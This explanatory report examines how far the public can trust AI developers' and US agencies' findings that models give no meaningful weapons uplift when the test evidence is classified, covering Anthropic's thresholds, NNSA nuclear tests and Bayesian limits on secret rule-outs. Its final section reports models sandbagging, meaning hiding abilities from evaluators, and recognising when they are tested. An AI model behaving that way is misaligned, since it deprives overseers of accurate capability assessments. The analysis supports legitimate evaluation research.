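# Public trust in AI weapons rule-outs whose supporting evidence cannot be published

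## What is a weapons rule-out, and why can some of its evidence not be published?

A weapons rule-out is a published finding that an AI model's uplift to a weapons effort, meaning the help it adds, stays below a stated threshold. Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. When the results are low enough, the developer announces this, usually in a system card, the document that reports a new model's tests and safety findings. Government agencies that test models also issue rule-outs. Some of the evidence, especially on nuclear weapons, comes from tests that the public is not allowed to see, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

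Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone trying to build a weapon, compared with what they could do without it. Testers therefore need to know that baseline as well as the model's score. For example, a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to a person who owns the textbook. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, set the baseline in its voluntary rulebook, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), as the online resources available in 2023. It assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work but no specialised expertise, and conceded in a footnote that the comparison "is hard to make in practice".

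A threshold is the amount of uplift at which the developer promises a response, such as stronger safeguards. It is well above zero, so a model can pass a rule-out and still give real help to a weapons maker. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 was below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

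### One rule-out, step by step

The rule-out for Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, is unusually well documented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers the model, which the company sells to the general public as Fable 5.1 with tighter safeguards.

Anthropic started from a threat model, a description of who might do harm, with what weapon, and where an AI would make the difference. In this one, a well-resourced team wants a new chemical or biological agent but lacks one of the few world-leading specialists who could design it. Anthropic published this description in full, but more detailed versions can stay private. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) mentions a list of specific CBRN capabilities of concern, which the company treated as sensitive and planned to share only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

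Specialists in chemical and biological defence then tested the model by trying to plan a catastrophe with its help, a practice known as red teaming. They mostly used a version without the training that makes it refuse. In a separate exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop fungus. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied automated tasks. One of them, which 57 skilled people had also attempted, involved predicting and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic described all this but did not publish the test items. Dyno's sequences remain unpublished, which also keeps them out of the models' training data.

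The graded results were mixed. Red teamers scored uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model about level with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. But on the RNA task, the model predicted better than the 90th-percentile human. In the fungus exercise, the graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the job would have been impossible without the model.

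Anthropic weighed these results without a formula and gave most weight to the red teamers' complaints. The red teamers found that the model rarely produced a new idea, went along with whatever framing the user supplied, sometimes misreported the literature, and presented guesses as if they were figures. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that a model with these faults cannot stand in for a scarce specialist. In the much shorter published sentence, Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", where CB-2 is the company's label for novel chemical and biological weapons.

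Only that last sentence is public by definition. Any earlier step can be kept secret, and secrecy does the most damage at the judgment, because another reader might have reached a different conclusion from the same mixed scores. Outsiders can at least see that the scores for Mythos 5.1 were mixed. In a nuclear case, the law can bar publication of the questions, the grades and most of the reasoning, leaving only an outline of the threat and the conclusion.

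### How the state-level threshold has changed

A state-level threshold is a capability limit based on the help a model could give a government's weapons program or a similarly resourced team, rather than a novice. Anthropic has rewritten its state-level threshold several times. The table leaves out the separate novice threshold, which has been in the policy throughout the period.

| Policy version | In force from | Who receives the help | What crosses the line | Weapons |
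|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | No state-level threshold | – | – |
| 2.1, 2.2 | March, May 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | Substantial uplift, for example a novel design or a much faster process | CBRN |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Significant help towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Chemical, biological |
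| 3.3, 3.4 | May, July 2026 | A well-resourced team | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Chemical, biological |

The October 2024 policy contained only the novice threshold. Anthropic added the phrase about state programs on March 31, 2025, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The phrase named nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's working definition covered only biology. Under that definition, the model would have to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. In 2025, there was no public standard for what would count as "substantial uplift" to a state's nuclear program.

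Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) then removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds, along with the reference to state programs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also omits them. Its closest threshold covers automated research in fields that could upset the balance of power, with weapons development as one example. For now, Anthropic tests under that threshold only for automation of AI research itself.

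Footnotes in version 3.4 make the wording more precise. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs. The scarce experts number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and the baseline is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. Such a team is far smaller than a national weapons program. A rule-out under version 3.4 therefore applies to a well-funded laboratory and should not be read as covering a ministry with thousands of staff, its own test data and different bottlenecks.

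Anthropic said it rewrote its threshold in May 2026 to track the threat of concern more closely. The new wording, "functionally substitute", is easier to picture than "significantly help", but it is also harder to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the new wording looks only at replacing scarce experts and excludes other ways a model could help. One excluded way is greatly speeding up a competent team's existing work, which the 2025 wording would have counted. In August, Anthropic said its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The first part of that statement would arguably have come close to crossing the February threshold, although that threshold also required damage far beyond COVID-19.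 The change had less practical effect than the wording suggests, because Anthropic put expanded biology safeguards on Mythos 5 and 5.1 anyway.

Other developers set their thresholds differently. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the "Critical" level for biology and chemistry in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its CBRN level at uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale, a level that does not extend to state programs.

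### Four grounds for withholding evidence

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that argue how much danger its models pose. The reasons it lists for cutting passages from them include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. For weapons evidence, it is more useful to distinguish four kinds of restriction by who has the power to lift them.

Restricted Data is the US legal category for nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The definition has no exception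 for private work. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material was published elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine can bind a private citizen. On the government's reading, a model's correct answer to a bomb-design question could be Restricted Data even if nobody with a clearance helped produce it.

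The Department of Energy decides what to release from this category. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must also agree, and the president settles any dispute between them.

Other information is classified under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The government must own, produce or control the information, and an authorised official must decide that disclosing it could be expected to damage national security. The most relevant kind here is intelligence about foreign weapons programs. The classifying agency or the president can release it. If a company works out something similar from open sources, its work does not fall under the order merely because an agency holds a classified version, so this category is narrower than Restricted Data.

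Some evidence is unclassified but still dangerous to publish. Examples include the scenarios that red teamers wrote with Mythos 5.1 and prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The developer usually decides whether to publish such material, and it can share it privately with people it trusts. But export-control law limits the sharing of some unclassified technical data, and the Energy Department can restrict certain unclassified information about nuclear facilities and weapon components.

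The last reason to withhold evidence is that it contains trade secrets, which here are training methods, model architecture, and test sets that took money to build. The owner of a trade secret may publish it at will, but the owner is not always the AI developer. Anthropic, for example, would need Dyno's consent to publish Dyno's sequences.

A company can thus publish its own secrets but not the government's. Anthropic could release all its red-team transcripts, subject to its contracts and export law, and would be responsible for the consequences. It could not lawfully publish even one Restricted Data test question, including to rebut a charge that it was hiding a bad result. Several grounds for withholding may also apply to the same passage, in which case the developer could not make it publishable just by waiving its trade secrets.

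### Why secrecy weighs most on state-level findings

Testing whether an AI model would help a novice build a weapon requires mostly public information. The tester compares the model's help with what a novice could find using a search engine and a library, and can draw on published methods. Scientists in a state weapons program have already read the open literature, so a model gives them uplift only if it helps with problems the literature does not solve. In nuclear weapons, governments have kept the solutions to most of those problems secret for eighty years.

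The test questions are therefore sensitive before any model answers them, because a good question about a bottleneck reveals where the bottleneck is. The answer key is even more sensitive, because both true and false claims about weapon design circulate in public, and officially marking one "correct" would help a foreign designer. A table of scores by topic could also reveal sensitive information.

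The baseline is a separate problem because it is what a particular program already knows. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment for the judgment that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. But a tester also has to know what those programs' scientists can and cannot do, and an agency that published its answer would show those states how well it can see into their laboratories. Without the baseline, a tester can infer little about uplift from a raw score. A model that answers 80 percent of a set of hard questions would greatly help a program that could answer half of them, but it would add almost nothing for a program that could answer them all.

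To judge whether an AI model would help a state build nuclear weapons, evaluators compare what the state could do with the model to what it could do without it. The secret evidence includes both sides of that comparison. Governments and developers have run such tests on AI models under classification.

### The contrast with biology

Much of the relevant biology is published in journals, and universities, companies and nonprofits can write serious tests without a security clearance. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic could publish Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the test next to the human experts' average of 0.221, and readers can dispute the comparison.

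In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, outside reviewers examined the public evidence and agreed that the model probably falls below the threshold. But they criticized the decision for relying heavily on what may have been fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. They also estimated that the human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do. They were most troubled that Anthropic had reported no third-party assessment of this risk, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test in other areas.

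Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute a premise of many such assessments, that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and to past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. If they are right, a test that finds a model short on hands-on skill is falsely reassuring. The bomb case is weaker evidence about viruses, which are harder to produce and handle, but anyone with the training can judge the comparison.

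Some evidence about biological weapons is not public, because intelligence agencies classify what they know about state programs and developers withhold transcripts and scenarios that could help an attacker. In biology, however, the developer controls most of the unpublished evidence. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data and ask the company follow-up questions, as SecureBio had done for a recent Anthropic risk report. Anthropic could agree to that for most of the biological evidence without asking any government.

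## What has the public been told about classified tests of AI models?

A developer can hire experts to test a model's knowledge of biology, but it needs a government to test for knowledge of nuclear weapons, because only people with the right clearance know which answers are correct. In the United States, much of that knowledge is held by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The NNSA has tested Anthropic's Claude models since April 2024. The public knows roughly how it ran these tests, but neither the agency nor the company has published the results.

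### The nuclear tests of Claude

Anthropic disclosed the arrangement in November 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA specialists red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program that ran through February 2025. They looked for ways people could misuse the models, for example to develop a weapon. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed no frontier model had entered before.

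Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Smith's statement explains why the agency ran the tests but does not reveal the results. Anthropic withheld the results because the work was sensitive, but said it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

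The NNSA's first tests came too late to affect the release of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had put on sale in March 2024, a month before the agency began testing. Much of the work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also seems to have followed its launch in June.

In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had gone to the government because nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that assessing the risk is "challenging for a private company acting alone".

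### What the system cards reported

Anthropic described the division of labour most fully in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It wrote that it ran no nuclear tests of its own, that it would not publish the NNSA's results, and that the agency gave it only high-level metrics and guidance to protect sensitive information. Anthropic therefore relied on a summary to judge the nuclear risk of its models. It did not disclose how many people had tested the models, what they had asked, or what score would have worried them.

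The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) kept a short nuclear section. In the Opus 4.6 card, the chemical and nuclear sections together take up less than a page, while the biological section runs for more than ten. Yet Anthropic announced a single finding for all three risks, that the model did not cross "CBRN-4", the state-level threshold then in force, whose definition mentioned nuclear weapons.

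Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made that decision. They worked from a report that the company's biology, cyber and "Takeoff Intel" teams had written and a separate internal team had criticised. In the same card, Anthropic repeated a warning from the Opus 4.5 card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It said this was because its models were nearing or passing the scores it had used as early proxies for the thresholds, and because some parts of the thresholds were hard to measure. Readers can check that warning against the published biology scores, but they cannot tell whether it also applied to nuclear weapons.

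Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its voluntary thresholds in February 2026, and the nuclear section then disappeared from its model cards. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear ones, according to its table of contents. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarised its findings on chemical and biological weapons and on risks from the models' autonomy, but gave no nuclear finding in that summary. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) went through the next card section by section and listed biology as the only weapons topic, although it mainly covered what was new.

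Anthropic still undertakes to assess nuclear and radiological threats, but it no longer reports its conclusion where readers used to find it. On its Transparency Hub's page about voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic explains that it now assesses these threats under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. On the same page it names three outside evaluators, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR, but not the NNSA. The list only gives examples, so the omission proves little. The 2026 breach between Anthropic and the US government, reported in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*, is another reason to wonder whether the tests continue.

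OpenAI used to publish its own nuclear assessment. In the February 2025 system card for its research agent, deep research, it reported scores on nuclear and radiological questions that it had prepared without classified information. It acknowledged that this limited the assessment and that a thorough one would need the Energy Department's help. Two months later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks to a list of research topics. Under that version, a system card needs a finding on biology and chemistry but not on nuclear weapons.

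Google DeepMind has reported on nuclear weapons as part of a combined finding on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it made its own judgment that the model had not reached the company's CBRN threshold. It said the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but seldom anything new or complete enough to significantly help an attacker with low or medium resources.

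None of the three companies has recently published a separate finding about how much its models could help a state build nuclear weapons. Anthropic came closest with Opus 4.6, but its nuclear conclusion was one part of a four-part verdict.

### The other government testers

President Biden laid out a larger program in an October 2024 national security memorandum. He told the Energy Department, chiefly through the NNSA, to build facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests of AI models, using Restricted Data and classified intelligence about threats. The plan included automated tests, red-teaming by human experts, and a secure way to bring in companies' models. The memorandum is the most detailed public description of what a classified nuclear test of an AI model should contain. The Energy Department has published little about how much of the program exists.

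The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the government's main point of contact for AI companies, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In November it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which brought in the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The task force was meant to pool expertise on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, among other subjects.

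In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put it in charge of unclassified evaluations. Its public brief emphasised hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the next month, said CAISI should also work with agencies that have nuclear expertise. The center therefore gets classified weapons knowledge for its tests mainly from its partners. The public can see the list of partners, but not which of them tested which model.

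Even in biology, a published account of testing can omit the results, as the Opus 4.5 system card does for CAISI's tests. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had one week with the model, including at least two or three days of red teaming, and looked at whether it could suggest accurate protocols and new ideas for biological threats. Anthropic did not explain whether CAISI's findings were classified, sensitive or not ready.

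The government has been more open in the past. In November 2024, the month Anthropic disclosed the NNSA pilot, the American institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biology, hacking and software development, and included the tasks and scores. At the same time, NNSA staff were testing a version of the same model but published nothing.

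The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has also published test results but not the questions. In May 2024 it reported that several models had answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It did not name the models, so readers could not check any company's rule-out against the scores.

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists there and at the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said that the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and that its own staff with security clearances would advise on safety. These scientists are users rather than testers, but people who design and maintain warheads are well placed to notice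 whether a model speeds up their work. Their observations are evidence about uplift to a state program, and they do not have to appear in a system card.

### How much more the public learns about biology

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported a virology trial just before the CAISI section. PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme. Anthropic had decided beforehand that scores more than twice as high with the model, or fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18, would be an important warning sign.

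The experts with Claude scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, just under the limit of 2. They made an average of 5.8 critical errors, which was somewhat further from the limit for errors. Anthropic also disclosed that this trial lasted four days and the previous model's lasted two, and warned that a protocol on paper may correlate poorly with laboratory work. A sceptical reader can argue that 1.97 is effectively 2, or that a limit of 2 was too strict, but has no such figure to dispute for the nuclear tests.

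Anthropic has also publicly admitted that one of its tests was poor. For Mythos 5.1, it used a SecureBio exercise in which the model designs DNA fragments that could get past the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. The model met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. But Anthropic warned that the automatic marking might reject some workable designs and pass others that would never produce a working virus, and it plans to retire the test. If an NNSA test had a similar flaw, outsiders could not discover it.

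Outsiders can also use the published record to follow the tests over time. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* traces the newest automated test for novel weapons, the RNA design task, to May 2026, when it first appeared with Claude Opus 4.8.

In November, Anthropic added two exercises for Mythos 5.2, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths, with 16 participants each. Thirteen people in the first and fourteen in the second said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who could see these scores, agreed that the model falls short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method will detect when a model does cross it.

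The table sets out what the testers or developers disclosed in six cases.

| Case and tester | Weapon type | Method | Number of testers | Threshold | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude, from April 2024 | Nuclear, radiological | Outline only | No | No | No | No |
| US and UK institutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Biological, within a wider test | Yes | Mostly automated tests | None set | Yes | Yes |
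| OpenAI, deep research, February 2025 | Nuclear, radiological (unclassified) | Yes | Automated tests | In words | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Biological | Outline only | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic with outside experts, Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Chemical, biological | Yes, without the test items | For some tests | In words | Yes, with scores | Yes |
| NSA-led benchmark under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026 | None (hacking ability) | No | No | No | To developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | No |

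Secrecy law cannot explain the whole pattern. The CAISI row is as empty as the NNSA row, although it concerns biology, on which Anthropic published much other evidence in the same card. OpenAI was able to publish a nuclear assessment by using only unclassified material, though it admitted that this left the test incomplete.

### A secret standard for hacking ability

The last row concerns Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It covers the hacking ability of AI models, not nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but it is relevant as the clearest current example of a government setting a pass mark for AI models that is secret by design.

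Trump's order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency separate from the NNSA, makes the decision. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, other officials of the Department of War. It is not entirely clear from the order whether the director sets only the threshold or also rules on each model.

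The agencies also had to design a framework for companies that want to take part. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, under terms that protect the company's confidential information. The White House ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licence or approval for new models. In August an unnamed official said the agencies had finished the framework on time and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

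The public knows more about who makes the decisions than it does for the NNSA tests, but less about how they are made. It knows which office is responsible and whom that office must consult. However, the benchmark and threshold are secret, and officials don't have to publish a result, their reasons or any disagreement among themselves. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to them.

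Because testing is voluntary, the lack of a government designation for a released model is ambiguous. The NSA may have tested the model and found it below the threshold, or the company may never have submitted it. Outsiders cannot tell which unless someone discloses that a test took place. The NNSA arrangement has the same problem, since Anthropic has not published a list of the models the agency tested.

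### What the critics asked for

In October 2025, Matthew Gault asked outside experts about the NNSA's work for a WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon. Will It Work?* The article was prompted by a classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA had built together to filter dangerous nuclear conversations. The classifier reached 96 percent accuracy in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic's Marina Favaro told Gault that the NNSA had continued to red-team successive Claude models and send the company feedback.

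Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was unconvinced. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argued that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Anthropic never trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, Claude would fail the NNSA's questions whether or not they were thorough, so its failure would reveal little about their thoroughness. She concluded that a classifier based on such an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge would be far from adequate.

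Her objection weakens the test more than the rule-out. If a model gives no dangerous help because it lacks the knowledge, a finding of low uplift for that model would still be true. But the result would not be evidence that the next model is safe, or that the questions would have caught a dangerous one.

The premise about training data has also become less convincing. Weapons physics draws on open science, and a capable model might work out things that nobody taught it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Khlaaf's point still has some force where a weapons program depends on measurements from secret experiments, because a model cannot use reasoning to replace data that only an experiment can supply.

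Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, took the danger more seriously. He did not find current models very worrying in most cases, but thought it prudent to prepare for what models might do in five years. He could imagine an AI pulling together scattered physics papers on implosion lenses, the shaped explosives that compress a bomb's core. He complained that Anthropic had not explained in enough detail which risk it was worried about. He also warned that, because of the secrecy, the public has to trust whoever decides what goes into the classifier.

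Stephenson was asking for a threat model, and Anthropic already publishes one for chemical and biological weapons. For nuclear risks, official descriptions do not specify even the basic scenario. Smith spoke to Axios of "nuclear or radiological risks", which could mean anything from warhead design to a conventional bomb that scatters radioactive material. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, gives the example in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* of attackers targeting sites that process nuclear or radiological material. The Forum says it will release work on these threats only after experts have reviewed it. A developer could name the scenario, the kind of attacker and the general bottleneck without publishing any test questions.

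Both organisations responded to Gault in general terms, and neither supplied the risk model that Stephenson wanted. Smith said the NNSA's expertise in nuclear and radiological security made it uniquely placed to help guard against such risks. An Anthropic spokesperson said that much of the company's safety work is meant to anticipate future risks, and that working with the NNSA lets it assess them properly and build safeguards. Anthropic thereby concedes part of Khlaaf's case, because a company preparing for future models can justify testing its current ones even if the tests showed little.

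## How much does a conclusion prove when its evidence is secret?

When an agency or developer announces that a model gives no significant uplift but keeps the evidence secret, outsiders have only its word. How much the announcement proves depends on how likely the agency or developer would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can put rough numbers on this.

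The calculation needs three probabilities. The prior, p, is the probability an outsider gives to uplift above the threshold before hearing the statement. The test's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it detects uplift when uplift is present. The third, h, is the probability that a positive finding would reach the public, rather than a rule-out appearing anyway. Even if nobody lies, h can be below 1, because a manager may read a borderline score generously or a warning may be left out of a summary sent from a classified laboratory to the developer.

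Imagine 1,000 models, with p at 20 percent, so that 200 of them give uplift above the threshold. If s is 0.9 and h is 1, the testers catch and report 180 of the 200 and wrongly clear the other 20. Leaving false alarms aside, they also clear the 800 models that are below the threshold. That makes 820 rule-outs, of which 20 are false, or about 2 percent. In general, the probability of uplift after the statement is:

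p(1 − sh) / (p(1 − sh) + 1 − p)

The table applies the formula to four illustrative cases. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published a value of s or h for the nuclear tests of Claude.

| Case | s | h | Uplift still present if p = 20% | Uplift still present if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test, full reporting | 0.9 | 1 | 2% | 9% |
| Sensitive test, patchy reporting | 0.9 | 0.7 | 8% | 27% |
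| Weak test, full reporting | 0.5 | 1 | 11% | 33% |
| Outsider knows neither value | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 16% | 43% |

The last row describes an outsider who thinks every value of s and h is equally likely. The statement lowers that person's estimate only from 20 percent to 16 percent, even though the classified work behind it may have taken months.

Since s and h appear only as a product, a weakness in either one has the same effect. A rule-out from a scrupulous agency whose test misses half the dangerous models is as reassuring as one from a company that has a perfect test but hides half its bad results. The last column also matters for successive models, because the prior should rise as models become more capable. The same test and the same sentence then leave more doubt about each new generation.

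The formula assumes that a tester who withholds a positive finding issues a rule-out instead. An honest tester might say nothing, and the law might require this if the finding were classified. In that case, the published rule-outs are as strong evidence as if h were 1, and the doubt shifts to models nobody has made a statement about. The lack of nuclear sections in Anthropic's recent system cards fits that pattern, but the company's change of thresholds explains it at least as well.

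### Showing that the test works

A tester who repeats the conclusion gives outsiders no new information, because the second announcement depends on the same s and h. Even another agency's agreement adds little if it relied on the same test. Evidence about s is more useful. An outsider who puts h at 0.9 but knows nothing about s should put the chance of uplift at about 12 percent after a rule-out. Proof that the tester reports everything would lower this only to 11 percent, while proof that s is 0.9 would lower it to under 5 percent.

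In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research lab of a security company, showed that running more tests for harmful outputs is a poor substitute for using a more sensitive test. In one example, a model gives no harmful answers on a 520-prompt benchmark, and the tester wants to know whether it gives them once in 1,000 prompts or half as often. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, which would lower a 20 percent prior to 16 percent. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is still half of it, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds. In the first example, one failed attempt by a skilled team that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts.

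Kaur did not claim that any weapons risk is that rare. Weapons tests mainly measure whether a model can help at all, and less how often it does, so the arithmetic fits them loosely. But a test must still distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur noted that a method that succeeds against both alike provides no evidence. If a test flagged 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of safe ones, a rule-out would leave the chance of uplift at 14 percent, not 2 percent. Testers therefore need to know their false-alarm rate too.

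Medicine had a similar problem. Early drug regulators treated the absence of side effects in small trials as a sign of safety. Kaur wrote that after disasters such as thalidomide, the field came to require trials with enough statistical power to support a claim of safety. Doctors also learned to ask how large a harm a trial could have missed.

Testers can measure sensitivity with a positive control, a case in which they already know that the right answer is "uplift". For example, a hospital laboratory runs a sample known to contain a virus alongside its patients' samples. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory throws out the whole batch.

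A weapons agency could do the same by secretly having a retired warhead designer answer the chat in place of the model. If the graders saw no uplift from the designer's help, they would probably miss uplift from a model too. The agency could also train a model on classified design documents inside a secure facility and mix it in with the models under test. That control would be more realistic but also dangerous, because the agency would have built the thing it was worried about and would have to guard or destroy it.

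Testers could publish how many controls they caught without revealing anything about weapons. If they caught 10 out of 10, outsiders could be 95 percent confident that sensitivity was above about 74 percent. At 74 percent sensitivity, with full reporting, a rule-out would leave a 6 percent chance of uplift. Testers would have to catch about 30 out of 30 to support a sensitivity of 90 percent. The controls would also have to be hard enough to detect, because a designer who explains everything is easier to spot than a model that saves a weapons program six months. Testers should therefore publish how much help each control gave.

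An agency has reason to hesitate, because foreign governments would learn from a poor count that a cleared model might still be worth trying. It might therefore publish only good counts, which brings back the doubt about h. A dishonest tester could also invent the numbers, since positive controls mainly protect against honest mistakes, such as the faulty marking that Anthropic admitted in its DNA-fragment exercise. Heidy Khlaaf's objection to the NNSA's work was also about sensitivity.

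### Why weak prompting makes a test less sensitive

A model may fail a question asked once in plain words, then answer it when given worked examples, software tools, more computing time or extra training. Researchers call bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation". Weak elicitation lowers s because the result then depends on the testers' effort as well as the model's ability. If a test would catch 90 percent of dangerous models at full effort, but brief prompting brings out the ability in only half of those, s falls to 0.45. With full reporting, a rule-out would then leave a 12 percent chance of uplift.

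*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers use a model whose safeguards do not suppress its abilities and aim for the performance a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It also notes that testers could always improve the result further, so the right amount of effort is an open question. For a state-level threshold, the bad actor may be a government with years to spend, whereas CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for one week.

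A model may also recognise a test and hold back. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested evaluators by giving them some models that secretly hid abilities, and found that prompting alone did not reliably bring those abilities out. As Kaur explained, extra questions may not help, because a model that hides an ability may do so on every question.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) still judged that measured performance could only show a need for further investigation, partly because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Classified tests may have the same weakness, because secret knowledge gives testers better questions and a better answer key but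 does not necessarily help them get answers from a model that is holding back.

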